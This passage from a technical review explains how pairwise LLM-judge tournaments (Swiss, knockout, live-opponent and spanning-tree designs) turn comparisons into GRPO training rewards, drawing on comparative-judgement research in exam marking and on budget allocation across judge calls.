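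With up to four failed attempts, the software compares every pair. With n attempts, where n is five or more, it runs a Swiss tournament whose number of rounds is the smaller of

⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 and n − 1.

For eight failures, this gives five rounds of four matches, or 20 of the 28 possible comparisons. That is two rounds more than in the textbook Swiss tournament above. In each round, the software sorts the attempts by wins, pairs neighbours while avoiding rematches where possible, and randomises which transcript comes first.

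The Swiss schedule saves few comparisons, and for some group sizes it saves none. With seven failures, it uses 15 of the 21 possible comparisons, and with six it uses all 15. With five, as when three of the eight attempts pass, it uses 8 of 10.

The software then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results, counting strong preferences three times as much as slight ones. A penalty on large strengths keeps the estimates finite even for an attempt that won all its matches. The final reward adjustment is at most 0.15 in either direction, so an attempt that passes the tests always gets a higher reward than one that fails.

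This improved the policy in every setting Wu and colleagues tested. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and on the newer SWE-bench-Live Lite.

| Policy and training steps | Verified, tests only | Verified, with comparisons | Live, tests only | Live, with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
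| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

Random adjustments of the same maximum size gave 30.9 percent on Verified after 270 steps with the 14B policy, so the comparisons provided useful information. The comparisons lengthened training by about 20 percent, and the gains are modest. The reported standard deviations come from evaluating each trained policy three times and do not include variation between training runs, each of which took six to eight days on at least 64 processors.

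Wu and colleagues did not train a policy with all 28 comparisons or with 20 random ones, so these results don't show that the Swiss schedule was a good choice. The earlier results on fixed designs suggest that the precision of a ranking depends mainly on how many opponents each answer has. A fixed design with five opponents per attempt would also take 20 comparisons, but they could all run at once, whereas the Swiss tournament needs five successive rounds, with two long transcripts in each call. In preliminary tests, asking the policy to score all the attempts with the same outcome in one call brought no clear improvement, but Wu and colleagues did not tune that alternative.

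### Tournaments that train a judge or produce grades

A tournament can also take place before training, so that the number of judge comparisons does not grow with the number of training steps. *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a reward model for psychological counselling. The contestants were 12 language models, whereas in SWIM they were the answers in one group. Each model held long conversations with 100 simulated clients. A four-round Swiss tournament then covered 24 of the 66 possible pairings. For each pairing, the judge, DeepSeek-R1, compared the two models' conversations with every client, in both orders.

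An 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the verdicts, scored each answer separately while GRPO trained Qwen3-8B. The trained policy beat its original version in 59.5 percent of direct comparisons and lost in 26.0 percent. It improved on nine of twelve measures of counselling skill but became worse at handling crises, making suggestions and following ethical standards. Qwen3-8B was not among the 12 contestants, so the reward model scored its answers after learning only from other models' answers.

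Chen and colleagues compared the Swiss design with a full round-robin of six models and found no significant difference in the final ratings, although the Swiss tournament used 40 percent fewer comparisons. With only six models, however, three rounds include 9 of the 15 pairings, and each pairing combines 200 verdicts. As with SWIM, the result may therefore not apply to ranking answers to a single prompt.

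Chen and colleagues' judging method may be more useful for other long transcripts. When each pair was judged in both orders, the judge still favoured the first conversation in 56.8 percent of its verdicts and the second in 37.5 percent. Swapping the order gives both models the same benefit but leaves each verdict biased. They therefore split the conversations into stages and alternated which model came first at each stage. The first position then won 47.4 percent of verdicts and the second won 46.0 percent. This works only if the transcripts have matching stages, as these scripted counselling sessions do.

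Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) tested a knockout tournament for grading answers in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, but did not train a policy with it. The draw is random, and the judge scores both answers in every match. An answer's final grade is the average of its scores, so answers that lose in the first round can get different grades without extra comparisons, whereas in an ordinary knockout they would all tie.

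With three Llama models as judges, the average correlation with expert grades rose from 0.405 for pointwise scores to 0.441 for the knockout, and to 0.475 when the judge saw each pair in both orders. For university exam answers, both-order judging by the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, raised the correlation for individual questions from 0.615 to 0.648. But for translations, the same model's correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268, which Sandan and colleagues attribute to the second translation distracting the judge.

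More matches did not always make the grades more accurate either. With both-order judging, the grades of exam answers that survived the first round correlated with the experts' grades at 0.56, compared with 0.48 for answers that lost in that round. For translations, the correlation was lower for survivors (0.15) than for first-round losers (0.23). Part of this may be a selection effect, since survivors are probably closer in quality and so harder to tell apart. A knockout concentrates its later comparisons on those answers.

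## How do incomplete results become rewards, and does adaptive pairing distort them?

In a round-robin, every answer meets the same opponents, so win rates are comparable. *Tournament design* (2024), a review of the field, cites a 1980 result that in this case, counting wins is the only ranking rule that treats all players alike, never ranks a player higher for losing than for winning, and ignores matches between other players when it orders two players. The review warns that adding up results can be a problem in Swiss tournaments and other incomplete round-robins. Two answers with the same number of wins may have met very different opponents.

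### A Swiss tournament that misplaces two answers

Suppose a perfect judge compares eight answers, A (best) to H (worst), over three Swiss rounds. The first round uses the unlucky draw from the previous section, A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H. The second round is A–C, E–G, B–D and F–H, and the third is A–E, C–F, B–G and D–H. The table compares the advantages GRPO would compute from these wins with those it would compute from a full round-robin.

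| Answer | Opponents | Wins | Advantage | Advantage in a round-robin | Opponents' wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, E | 3 | +1.73 | +1.53 | 6 |
| B | A, D, G | 2 | +0.58 | +1.09 | 5 |
| C | D, A, F | 2 | +0.58 | +0.65 | 5 |
| D | C, B, H | 1 | −0.58 | +0.22 | 4 |
| E | F, G, A | 2 | +0.58 | −0.22 | 5 |
| F | E, H, C | 1 | −0.58 | −0.65 | 4 |
| G | H, E, B | 1 | −0.58 | −1.09 | 4 |
| H | G, F, D | 0 | −1.73 | −1.53 | 3 |

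D is better than E, but the update discourages D and encourages E because D lost to the second- and third-best answers, while E beat the sixth- and seventh-best.

With a perfect judge, A always finishes this kind of tournament with three wins, B with two, G with one and H with none. The draw decides which two of C, D, E and F get two wins and which two get one. Averaged over random draws, the better answers still win more, so the errors partly cancel across prompts. Averaging does not correct the spacing, because A and B are always one win apart, and so are B and G. In a round-robin, the gap between B and G is five times the gap between A and B.

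### Opponents' wins and evenly spaced ranks

Chess tournaments usually correct for this with the Buchholz score, the tie-break based on opponents' wins. The reasoning is that two wins against strong opponents are worth more than two against weak ones. It worked well in the previous section's Swiss example.

It does not help in the tournament above. B, C and E each lost to A and beat two of D, F and G, so their opponents have the same total number of wins. D, F and G are equal in the same way. No formula that treats all answers alike can separate B from E using these twelve results, so none can rank E below D without also ranking B below D. Only a further comparison, such as D against E, could reveal the mistake.

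Even when opponents' wins differ, a tie-break cannot move an answer past one with more wins. *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (2015) describes this as a jump in the ranking rule, where a player with slightly more points stays ahead no matter how weak their opponents were. Chess organisers tolerate this because it rarely affects who wins the tournament, but a policy update uses every answer's rank.

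Adjusting everyone's results for the opponents they faced can change a ranking substantially. *Ranking by pairwise comparisons for Swiss-system tournaments* (2015) re-ranked the teams of the 2010 Chess Olympiad using three measures that account for opponents. Zambia, officially 47th, fell to between 72nd and 79th, and Germany rose from 64th to between 37th and 60th. Germany's position varied by up to 23 places depending on the measure, so adjusting for opponents does not produce one obviously correct order.

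Once there is a final order, the software can turn it into rewards by place. In a group of N answers, the answer in place k gets

r = 1 − (k − 1)/(N − 1).

Zhang and colleagues used this rule for ArenaRL. It restores even spacing, and if there are no ties, the set of rewards is the same for every group. B, C and E are tied with identical records, but if the software listed them in an arbitrary order, their advantages would be +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22. Giving all three the average of their places makes each advantage +0.69.

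### Bradley-Terry strengths with a penalty

A Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for opponents throughout the ranking. A win over a strong answer raises an estimate more than a win over a weak one. Incomplete results usually require a penalty on large strengths. A common form picks the log-strengths u that maximise

Σ log [1 / (1 + e^−(u_winner − u_loser))] − (λ/2) Σ uᵢ²,

where the first sum covers the comparisons, the second covers the answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

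Suppose the judge makes only three comparisons among four answers. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D. Raw win rates put B and C level at one half, although B beat C. Without a penalty, the fit never settles. Raising A's strength by a small amount improves the fit at the rate

1 / (1 + e^(u_A − u_B)).

This rate shrinks as A's estimated strength grows but never reaches zero, so with no loss to hold the estimate down, a higher value always fits slightly better. The penalty pulls the estimate back toward zero at the rate λu_A, and the estimate settles where the two rates are equal. With λ = 0.1, it settles at u_A = 1.96, where the model gives A an 80 percent chance of beating B.

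| Method | A's strength | B's strength | A's advantage | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | – | – | +1.41 | 0.00 |
| Fit with λ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | +1.40 | +0.20 |
| Fit with λ = 0.1 | 1.96 | 0.55 | +1.36 | +0.38 |
| Fit with λ = 0.01 | 4.45 | 1.39 | +1.35 | +0.42 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | – | – | +1.34 | +0.45 |

D's values are the negatives of A's, and C's are the negatives of B's. Weakening the penalty a hundredfold makes A's strength eleven times as large, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so A's advantage barely changes. The penalty mainly affects the advantages of the middle answers, B and C. In this example, a very strong penalty gives the same advantages as raw wins, and a very weak one gives advantages that approach those from evenly spaced ranks.

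The fit can also break ties the wrong way, even with a perfect judge. In the previous section's Swiss tournament, B and C tied on both wins and Buchholz score. They never met, so the fit relies on indirect evidence to separate them. Each lost to A and beat F, but B's other win was over G and C's was over E. E is better than G, so a penalised fit wrongly puts C above B.

With either the Buchholz score or the Bradley-Terry fit, an answer's reward also depends on matches between other answers. If the judge wrongly prefers H to F, the reward of every answer that met F or H can change.

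Reasoning Arena, a training method described in the next section, also fits Bradley-Terry strengths. Wu and colleagues, whose software agents used a Swiss schedule, add several steps between the fitted strengths and the reward. They subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation, then set every score within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero. They compress the remaining scores with a smooth curve, then centre and scale them so that the largest is 0.15. For eight evenly spaced strengths, the adjustments would be ±0.150, ±0.123, ±0.035 and 0 for the middle two.

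In tests with the 14B policy, removing the curve lowered the share of tasks solved from 33.2 to 32.6 percent, and removing the zero band as well lowered it to 32.0 percent. These 0.6-point drops are too small to show that either part helps, since the three evaluation runs of the best policy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The zero band also cannot identify a group of equally good attempts, because dividing by the standard deviation first magnifies small random differences, and some attempt usually still gets an adjustment of 0.15 in size. The band can also hide a real difference when one attempt is clearly ahead and the other seven are level, because only the leading attempt's score lies outside the band and centring then reduces it to zero.

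### Random spanning trees

The smallest fixed design that links all N answers is a spanning tree, which has N − 1 pairs and no loops. The chain and the star are both spanning trees. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the tree at random. They sample five solutions to a problem from a model, have the same model judge the four pairs in the tree, and fit a Bradley-Terry model with the penalty above. They then repeat this with new trees.

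The penalty is essential here because a tree's results can never contradict each other, so without it the strengths would always grow without limit. In the reported tests, penalties stronger than λ = 1 performed worse, while weaker ones performed about as well as λ = 1.

One tree is a weak basis for rewards. In a random tree of eight answers, an average of 3.6 answers have only one opponent, and a single wrong verdict can misplace a whole branch. Two trees take 14 comparisons but repeat 1.75 pairs on average, which leaves about 12 different pairs. The cube design described earlier covers 12 different pairs in 12 comparisons and gives each answer exactly three opponents.

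Random trees may be more useful for checking a ranking. Chaudhury and colleagues measure how much the ranking changes from one tree to the next, and find that unstable rankings tend to go with wrong answers on reasoning tasks. The measure carried little information on questions that mainly require looking up facts, and they did not train a policy with it. Because the trees do not depend on earlier verdicts, this kind of check avoids a problem that adaptive designs have had in educational testing.

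### Adaptive comparison in exam marking

Examiners have for years used comparisons to mark open-ended work. In comparative judgement, judges see pairs of essays or portfolios and pick the better one from each pair, and a Bradley-Terry model converts their choices into marks. In adaptive comparative judgement, software uses the results so far to pair pieces of similar estimated quality.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a 2009 trial in which 28 judges made about 3,400 comparisons of about 350 design portfolios, fewer than 6 percent of the possible pairs. The first four rounds followed a Swiss schedule. Later rounds paired portfolios so that one had estimated odds of about two to one of beating the other. The reported reliability was 0.95, which is very high for school examinations.

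That figure is the scale separation reliability,

(V − E) / V,

where V is the variance of the estimated strengths and E is their average squared standard error. Examiners read it as the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences. But V and E both come from the same fitted model. If the estimates spread out too far, V rises and so does the apparent reliability. Suppose the standard error is 0.8 and the strengths have a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a reliability of 0.72. Stretching the standard deviation to 4.5 without changing the standard error raises it to 0.97, with no new information about the essays.

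*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability in this way. Random data could produce an apparent reliability above 0.8.

A three-round Swiss tournament of eight answers shows how this can happen. It always ends with one answer on three wins, three on two, three on one and one on none, whether the judge is perfect or picks winners at random. If the judge picks at random, the answer with three wins was just lucky, but its last opponent had already won twice and so looks strong. The fit therefore counts that final win as evidence of exceptional quality.

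Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give a similar explanation for items that really differ in quality. When two strong items of nearly equal quality are compared, one has to win, and the fit then overrates it for beating a strong opponent. Further comparisons would correct the estimate, but there are rarely enough of them. Adaptive pairing makes sets of verdicts that produce extreme estimates more likely, although the same verdicts on the same pairs would give the same estimates under any schedule.

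### The test on real essays

Critics argued that the simulations did not represent real judging. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore compared adaptive and non-adaptive judging of English essays. They also compared all pairs in a subset of the essays to measure how much the adaptive design had stretched the scale. The adaptive design had a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.82 when they used the all-pairs results. The non-adaptive design had a reliability of 0.70.

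The adaptive design may still have been more precise, since 0.82 is higher than 0.70. But the non-adaptive marks correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for another essay. The study therefore gives clear evidence of inflation but no clear evidence that adaptive pairing improved the order.

Kimbell reports a more worrying case, in which two panels used the adaptive software to judge the same International Baccalaureate essays separately. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work with the same software, reliability was about 0.9 and the rankings of separate panels correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. The reliability figure alone therefore did not show how closely separate panels would agree.

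### Penalties that fail under Swiss pairing

Hamilton and Tawn tested whether a penalty could prevent the stretching. They simulated assessments of 100 items over 20 rounds, using either random or Swiss pairing, 1,000 times for each of three distributions of quality. They then fitted each set of results with each of four penalties. All four kept the bias small when the pairs were random. Under Swiss pairing, the estimates were too high for strong items and too low for weak ones with every penalty, though one penalty did much better than the rest.

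The penalty most common in comparative judgement adjusts an item's number of wins by

ε × (1 − 2 × its observed win rate).

In a Swiss schedule, strong items meet strong opponents, so their win rates stay near one half and the common penalty, which uses the observed win rate, almost disappears. The most successful penalty instead uses the win rate the model predicts against all the other items. Suppose a strong item wins 60 percent of its Swiss matches but would beat 95 percent of all the other items. With both constants at 0.3, the common penalty removes 0.06 of a win and the model-based penalty removes 0.27.

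Hamilton and Tawn also reanalysed the data from the essay experiment, which covered 150 essays with about 14 judgements each in the adaptive design and 13 in the random one. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated strengths. The combined column uses all the comparisons, including the round-robin, so it should be the closest to the true value.

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | Combined |
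|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | No finite estimate | 1.52 |
| Firth's general bias correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Observed win rate (0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Part-wins and part-losses against an average dummy item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Predicted win rate (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Predicted win rate (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

With adaptive pairs, the estimate depends more on the penalty than on anything else. The strongest penalty corrects the estimate from adaptive pairs but shrinks the one from random pairs too much, so no single setting suits both schedules. The study did not include the squared penalty that Wu and colleagues and Chaudhury and colleagues use. That penalty depends on each answer's estimated strength, so it would not weaken in a Swiss schedule as the common one does, but its weight would still have to suit the schedule.

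### Simulating the schedule to remove the bias

Hamilton and Tawn's repair estimates the bias by simulation. The software first fits the strengths as usual. It then simulates 40 new assessments in which those fitted strengths are the truth, keeping the original first-round pairs and letting the Swiss schedule choose the rest. It fits each simulated assessment in the same way. If the new estimates are on average more extreme than the strengths that generated them, the original estimates probably were too. The corrected strength is

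u_corrected = u − (average simulated estimate − u).

For example, if an item's original estimate is 2.0 and its simulated estimates average 2.6, the corrected strength is 1.4. In tests on 100 assessments for each schedule and distribution, this correction almost eliminated the bias under Swiss pairing and substantially reduced the error, whichever penalty produced the original estimates. It made little difference with random pairs.

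The repair needs no judge calls, and simulating 40 tournaments of eight answers takes little computation. But it hasn't been tested on groups that small. After three Swiss rounds, the initial estimates rest on three verdicts per answer, compared with 20 in the simulations. The repair also assumes that the judge's errors are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge consistently prefers long answers, the repair won't correct that bias, because the simulated tournaments are built on estimates that already count it as quality.

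### Less adaptive pairing and fixed references

Another remedy is to make the pairing less adaptive. Kimbell reports that the software's developers recommended a minimum gap between paired items and a minimum number of rounds before trusting the reliability figure. They recommended at least 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5 in log-strength, at which the stronger item wins 82 percent of the time, and 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Tom Bramley, who had raised the original objection, accepted a gap of 1.5 as sensible but still asked whether adaptivity was worthwhile when random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging. Neither minimum number of rounds is possible with eight answers unless pairs are repeated, because each answer has only seven possible opponents.

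Mixing in random pairs also helps in the long run. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, prove that their Bayesian model's estimates converge under adaptive pairing if the schedule occasionally chooses a pair at random. However, this guarantee applies as comparisons accumulate and offers little protection against distortion after only a dozen.

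A third approach compares new work only with a fixed reference set whose strengths are already known. In *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022) conclude that this removes the inflation. Their software first pairs a new essay with an average-quality reference, then with references close to the essay's latest estimate. The references' strengths never change, so a lucky win cannot raise the opponent's estimate along with the winner's.

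Their results support a narrower conclusion. They ranked 160 essays, removed 20, and placed them back using reference sets of different reliability, with ten comparisons per essay. The 20 essays' original scores had a standard deviation of 2.15.

| Reliability of the reference set | Comparisons per reference essay | Standard deviation of the 20 essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 3.40 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 3.26 |
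| 0.80 | 13 | 2.88 |
| 0.91 | 30 | 2.23 |

The inflation almost disappeared with the best reference set, but that set took 30 comparisons per essay to build. With the other three sets, the estimates stayed 34 to 58 percent too spread out. Verhavert and colleagues found no inflation in a simulation that gave the references their exact true strengths.

In training, every prompt would need its own calibrated references. Preparing these could be worthwhile if the run uses each prompt many times. But as the policy improves, its answers may beat all the references, and the comparisons would then no longer rank those answers.

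### What group normalisation cancels

Much of the dispute in educational testing is about the scale of the marks. If all the marks are stretched by the same factor, GRPO cancels the stretch when it divides by the standard deviation. The stretch would matter only if the software added the raw strengths to another reward, such as a test result, before dividing.

An uneven distortion remains. For example, eight answers might have evenly spaced strengths from 3.5 to −3.5, and adaptive pairing might move only the best and worst outwards, to 5 and −5. The best answer's advantage would then rise from 1.53 to 1.72, and the advantages of the next three would fall by 21 percent, to 0.86, 0.52 and 0.17. Replacing the strengths with evenly spaced ranks removes any distortion that keeps the answers in order, but it can't correct the order when a lucky answer finishes above a better one.

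The distortion should also be smaller in a group of eight answers than in a set of 100 essays. Wu and colleagues' five rounds cover 20 of the 28 possible pairs, so the schedule can leave out only eight, and seven rounds would cover them all. Schedules with only two or three rounds can be more selective. Chance differences in opponents don't favour any particular kind of answer, so much of their effect on the update is noise that averages out over prompts.

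Normalisation doesn't protect rules that act on apparent confidence, because they use the spread before it is normalised. A developer might stop judging a group once its estimated reliability reaches 0.7, or drop prompts whose answers seem too close. The first rule can stop too early. In Verhavert and colleagues' experiment, reaching an estimated reliability of 0.7 for the 20 essays took 76 comparisons with the least reliable reference set and 105 with the most reliable one. The formula helps explain this. The least reliable set had a standard deviation of 2.75 instead of 2.13, so the rule accepted a standard error of 1.51 instead of 1.17, which meant it stopped sooner and gave less accurate results.

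A safer check uses comparisons that the schedule did not choose. Before each tournament, the software can pick one pair at random, exclude it from the schedule and the fit, and have the judge compare it separately. This adds one comparison per group. Over 1,000 groups, the share of these verdicts that the fitted strengths predict correctly has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The check measures only how well the ranking predicts the judge's verdicts, so it cannot detect errors that the judge makes consistently.

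## Which prompts deserve the judge's calls?

The tournaments described so far use about the same number of comparisons on every group of a given size. A developer can also leave some groups unjudged, or repeat calls only where a single verdict is unreliable. The clearest test of leaving groups unjudged comes from mathematics, where a program can already check the final results.

### When a checker leaves a tie

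For a problem with a known result, a short program can mark each answer right or wrong at almost no cost. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO can learn from these marks alone. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the chance of such a unanimous group as

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ,

where p is the policy's pass rate on the prompt and N is the group size.

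| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Many training systems discard unanimous groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong, and sample new ones until the batch is full, which wastes those answers. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sends these groups to a judge instead, while mixed groups keep the checker's rewards and need no judge calls. In the paper's training runs, most unanimous groups were all wrong at first, and all-right groups became more common as the policy improved.

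### Live opponents

The judge receives the problem, the correct result and two answers, and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. Since the checker has already given both answers the same mark, the verdict depends mainly on their reasoning.

The judge starts comparing answers while the policy is still generating the rest of the group. It compares the second answer to finish with the first, and the third with both. It compares each later answer with three "live opponents", the finished answers that currently have the highest, median and lowest win rates. A group of eight therefore takes 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 28. A penalised Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into strengths, which the software rescales so that the best answer gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0.

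Suppose eight answers, ranked A (best) to H (worst), finish in the order D, G, A, F, C, H, B, E, and the judge is always right. When an even number have finished, the median here is the better of the two middle answers.

| New answer | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D | none | – |
| G | D | loses |
| A | D, G | beats both |
| F | A, D, G | beats G |
| C | A, D, G | beats D and G |
| H | A, D, G | loses to all three |
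| B | A, D, H | beats D and H |
| E | A, D, H | beats H |

The judge compares A and D with all seven other answers, but B, C, E and F with only three each. B and C have the same raw win rate, as do E and F. The fit wrongly ranks C above B and F above E, because C and F each beat G, while B and E each beat H, which is weaker than G. It orders the other 26 pairs correctly.

### Selecting groups and selecting pairs

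Zhou and colleagues trained Ministral-3-8B-Instruct on science and mathematics problems for 1,500 steps, with groups of eight answers. The main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. Each score below is an average over six benchmarks: four in competition mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one in programming.

| Reward | Groups judged | Calls per judged group | Average calls per group | Average score |
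|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 0% | – | 0 | 46.3 |
| Pointwise judge, every group | 100% | 8 | 8.0 | 47.3 |
| Pointwise judge, unanimous groups | 47% | 8 | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| All pairs, every group | 100% | 28 | 28.0 | 51.6 |
| All pairs, unanimous groups | 45% | 28 | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Live opponents, unanimous groups | 43% | 18 | 7.7 | 53.9 |

The live version cuts the average from 28 comparisons per group to 7.7. Most of this saving comes from judging only 43 percent of the groups. Using live opponents then removes 36 percent of the remaining comparisons. On a task without a checker, a developer could get only the saving from live opponents, which would leave 18 comparisons per group.

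Selecting groups also accounts for most of the improvement over judging every pair in every group. Judging all pairs only in unanimous groups raised the average score from 51.6 to 53.5. A likely reason is that the checker makes fewer mistakes than the judge in mixed groups, where a judging error can put a wrong answer above a right one. Live opponents added only 0.4 points, which may well be chance, since each design has only one reported score per benchmark. The version with live opponents scored 4.4 points higher than all pairs on the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics competition, but 3.2 and 3.1 points lower on the 2024 and 2025 editions.

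Pointwise scoring of unanimous groups gained 5.0 points over the checker alone, compared with 7.6 for the live version. It used about a quarter as much answer text, since each call contains one answer instead of two. The test may understate what pointwise scoring can do, because the judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0 for an incorrect answer, so many groups probably stayed tied. The policy had to generate 660 answers per step to fill a batch of 480, compared with about 460 when the judge compared pairs.

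The checker-only run generated 908 answers per step. Adding tournaments to unanimous groups halved that number and shortened each step by 27 to 41 percent. These reductions do not account for the processors needed to run the judge, which is a far larger model than the policy.

The checker-only run also trained on full batches, so full batches alone don't explain the higher scores. The judge added information about which reasoning was better, and some of that information may have come from its greater ability and access to the correct result. Training with two smaller judges, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-122B, also produced policies that scored well above the checker-only baseline.

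A risk of this method is that it always gives unanimous groups advantages of normal size, even when their answers are almost equally good. When every answer in a group is correct, the update still makes some of them less likely. Wu and colleagues limit this kind of adjustment to 0.15 for their software agents, but Reasoning Arena has no such limit. The judge's reasons can also be weak. In one published example, the correct result was 27. One answer was a guess of 41, and the other was 20, reached by extending a false pattern. The judge preferred the second answer partly because 20 was closer to 27.

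### Tasks with and without a checker

This kind of routing suits problems with a known numerical result, programs with tests, and proofs that a computer can verify. Developers can also choose which unanimous groups to judge. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a judge only on all-wrong groups, and only for the first three passes through the data, on the assumption that problems still unsolved by then are beyond the policy's ability. It reports that the judge's noise can cancel the benefit when the wrong answers are short or go wrong early. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) instead uses one judge call to rank all the answers that passed the checker. When the judge evaluated the same answers repeatedly, the rewards from this ranking had a variance of 0.016, compared with 0.026 for pointwise scores.

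Essays, travel plans and research reports have no checker for overall quality. A program can test a word limit or a required format, but once the policy has learned to meet those rules, all the answers in nearly every group will pass, and the group will need judging. Such tasks need another signal that takes little compute to choose which prompts to judge. AERO, for example, used disagreement among small reward models.

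Checkers and reward models need opposite rules for sending prompts to the judge. The judge is useful when a checker gives every answer the same mark, because the marks then provide no information about the answers' order. But if several reward models agree on which answer is better, they have already provided an order, and the judge may be unnecessary.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the second rule to individual pairs within each group. They trained a small reward model on about 6,800 human preferences and used it to compare all six pairs in each group of four answers. They sent a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, only if the pair looked unlike the reward model's training data. This measure of uncertainty is meant to leave out pairs that are familiar but evenly matched, since a stronger judge is little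 help with those.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with this method and with a baseline that sent about the same number of random pairs to the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Share of pairs judged | Arena-Hard, uncertain pairs | Arena-Hard, random pairs | AlpacaEval, uncertain pairs | AlpacaEval, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 28.1 | 25.40 | 25.40 |
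| 6–7% | 28.9 | 26.5 | 26.28 | 25.70 |
| 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 | 26.34 | 25.14 |
| 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 | 26.45 | 25.98 |

Selecting uncertain pairs beat random selection in all six comparisons. On MT-Bench, it was ahead at the two larger budgets and slightly behind at the smallest. The gains over using no judge were small, at most 1.7 points on Arena-Hard. No run sent every pair to the judge, so the results don't show how much of the possible improvement the selected pairs achieved.

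Counting calls also overstates the saving, because uncertain pairs took the judge longer. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, judging the most uncertain 24 percent of pairs took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for the same number of random pairs.

### More repeats where the judge is less consistent

Once a developer has chosen what to judge, they can use the remaining calls to score the same answers again. If a judge's scores for an answer have variance σ², the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n, so answers whose scores vary more need more repeated calls.

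Suppose a developer has 20 judge calls for two answers, one to a factual question and one to a request for advice. The judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for the factual answer and 3 for the advice.

| How the calls are split | Calls, first and second | Standard error, first | Standard error, second | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10 and 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
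| In proportion to variance | 2 and 18 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to standard deviation | 5 and 15 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Splitting the judge's calls in proportion to variance minimises the larger of the two errors, but here it gives the same average squared error as an equal split. Splitting them in proportion to standard deviation minimises the average squared error.

In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) aim to minimise the largest error. If the variances are known, their algorithm ROBIN uses each call on the answer with the highest σ²/n. A developer normally doesn't know them, so a second version, ROBIN-HOOD, first scores every answer the same number of times. It then follows the same rule with deliberately high estimates of the variances.

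The experiments tested the algorithms by simulating judge calls on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers. Two small judges had already scored each answer 30 times on each of four qualities, and the simulation drew from these scores. The main reported result, that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many calls as equal allocation for the same worst-case error, is roughly right. With 50,000 calls, its error was lower than that of equal allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and 6 to 22 percent higher in the other four.

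The initial scoring took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per answer. At that rate, a group of eight answers would need 160 calls before any adaptive allocation, almost six times as many as a round-robin. Shortening this phase can remove the benefit of adaptive allocation. When a setting cut the phase to 10,807 calls, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 calls it was about the same as with equal allocation.

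This method defines an answer's "true" score as the judge's long-run average, so an error the judge makes every time adds no variance and the answer looks well measured.

### Several judges at different prices

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the method to several judges. For each answer, the best choice is the judge with the lowest

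price per call × variance of its scores.

Suppose a small judge uses 1 unit of the budget per call and a large one uses 3. On a difficult answer, their variances are 4 and 1, so multiplying variance by units per call gives 4 for the small judge and 3 for the large one. The lower product is better, so the large judge should get the calls. With 12 units, averaging 12 calls to the small judge would give a variance of 4/12 = 0.33, and averaging 4 calls to the large judge would give 1/4 = 0.25. On an easy answer with variances of 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0.5 and 1.2, so the small judge is better. Splitting an answer's budget between judges never improves on using the best one alone.

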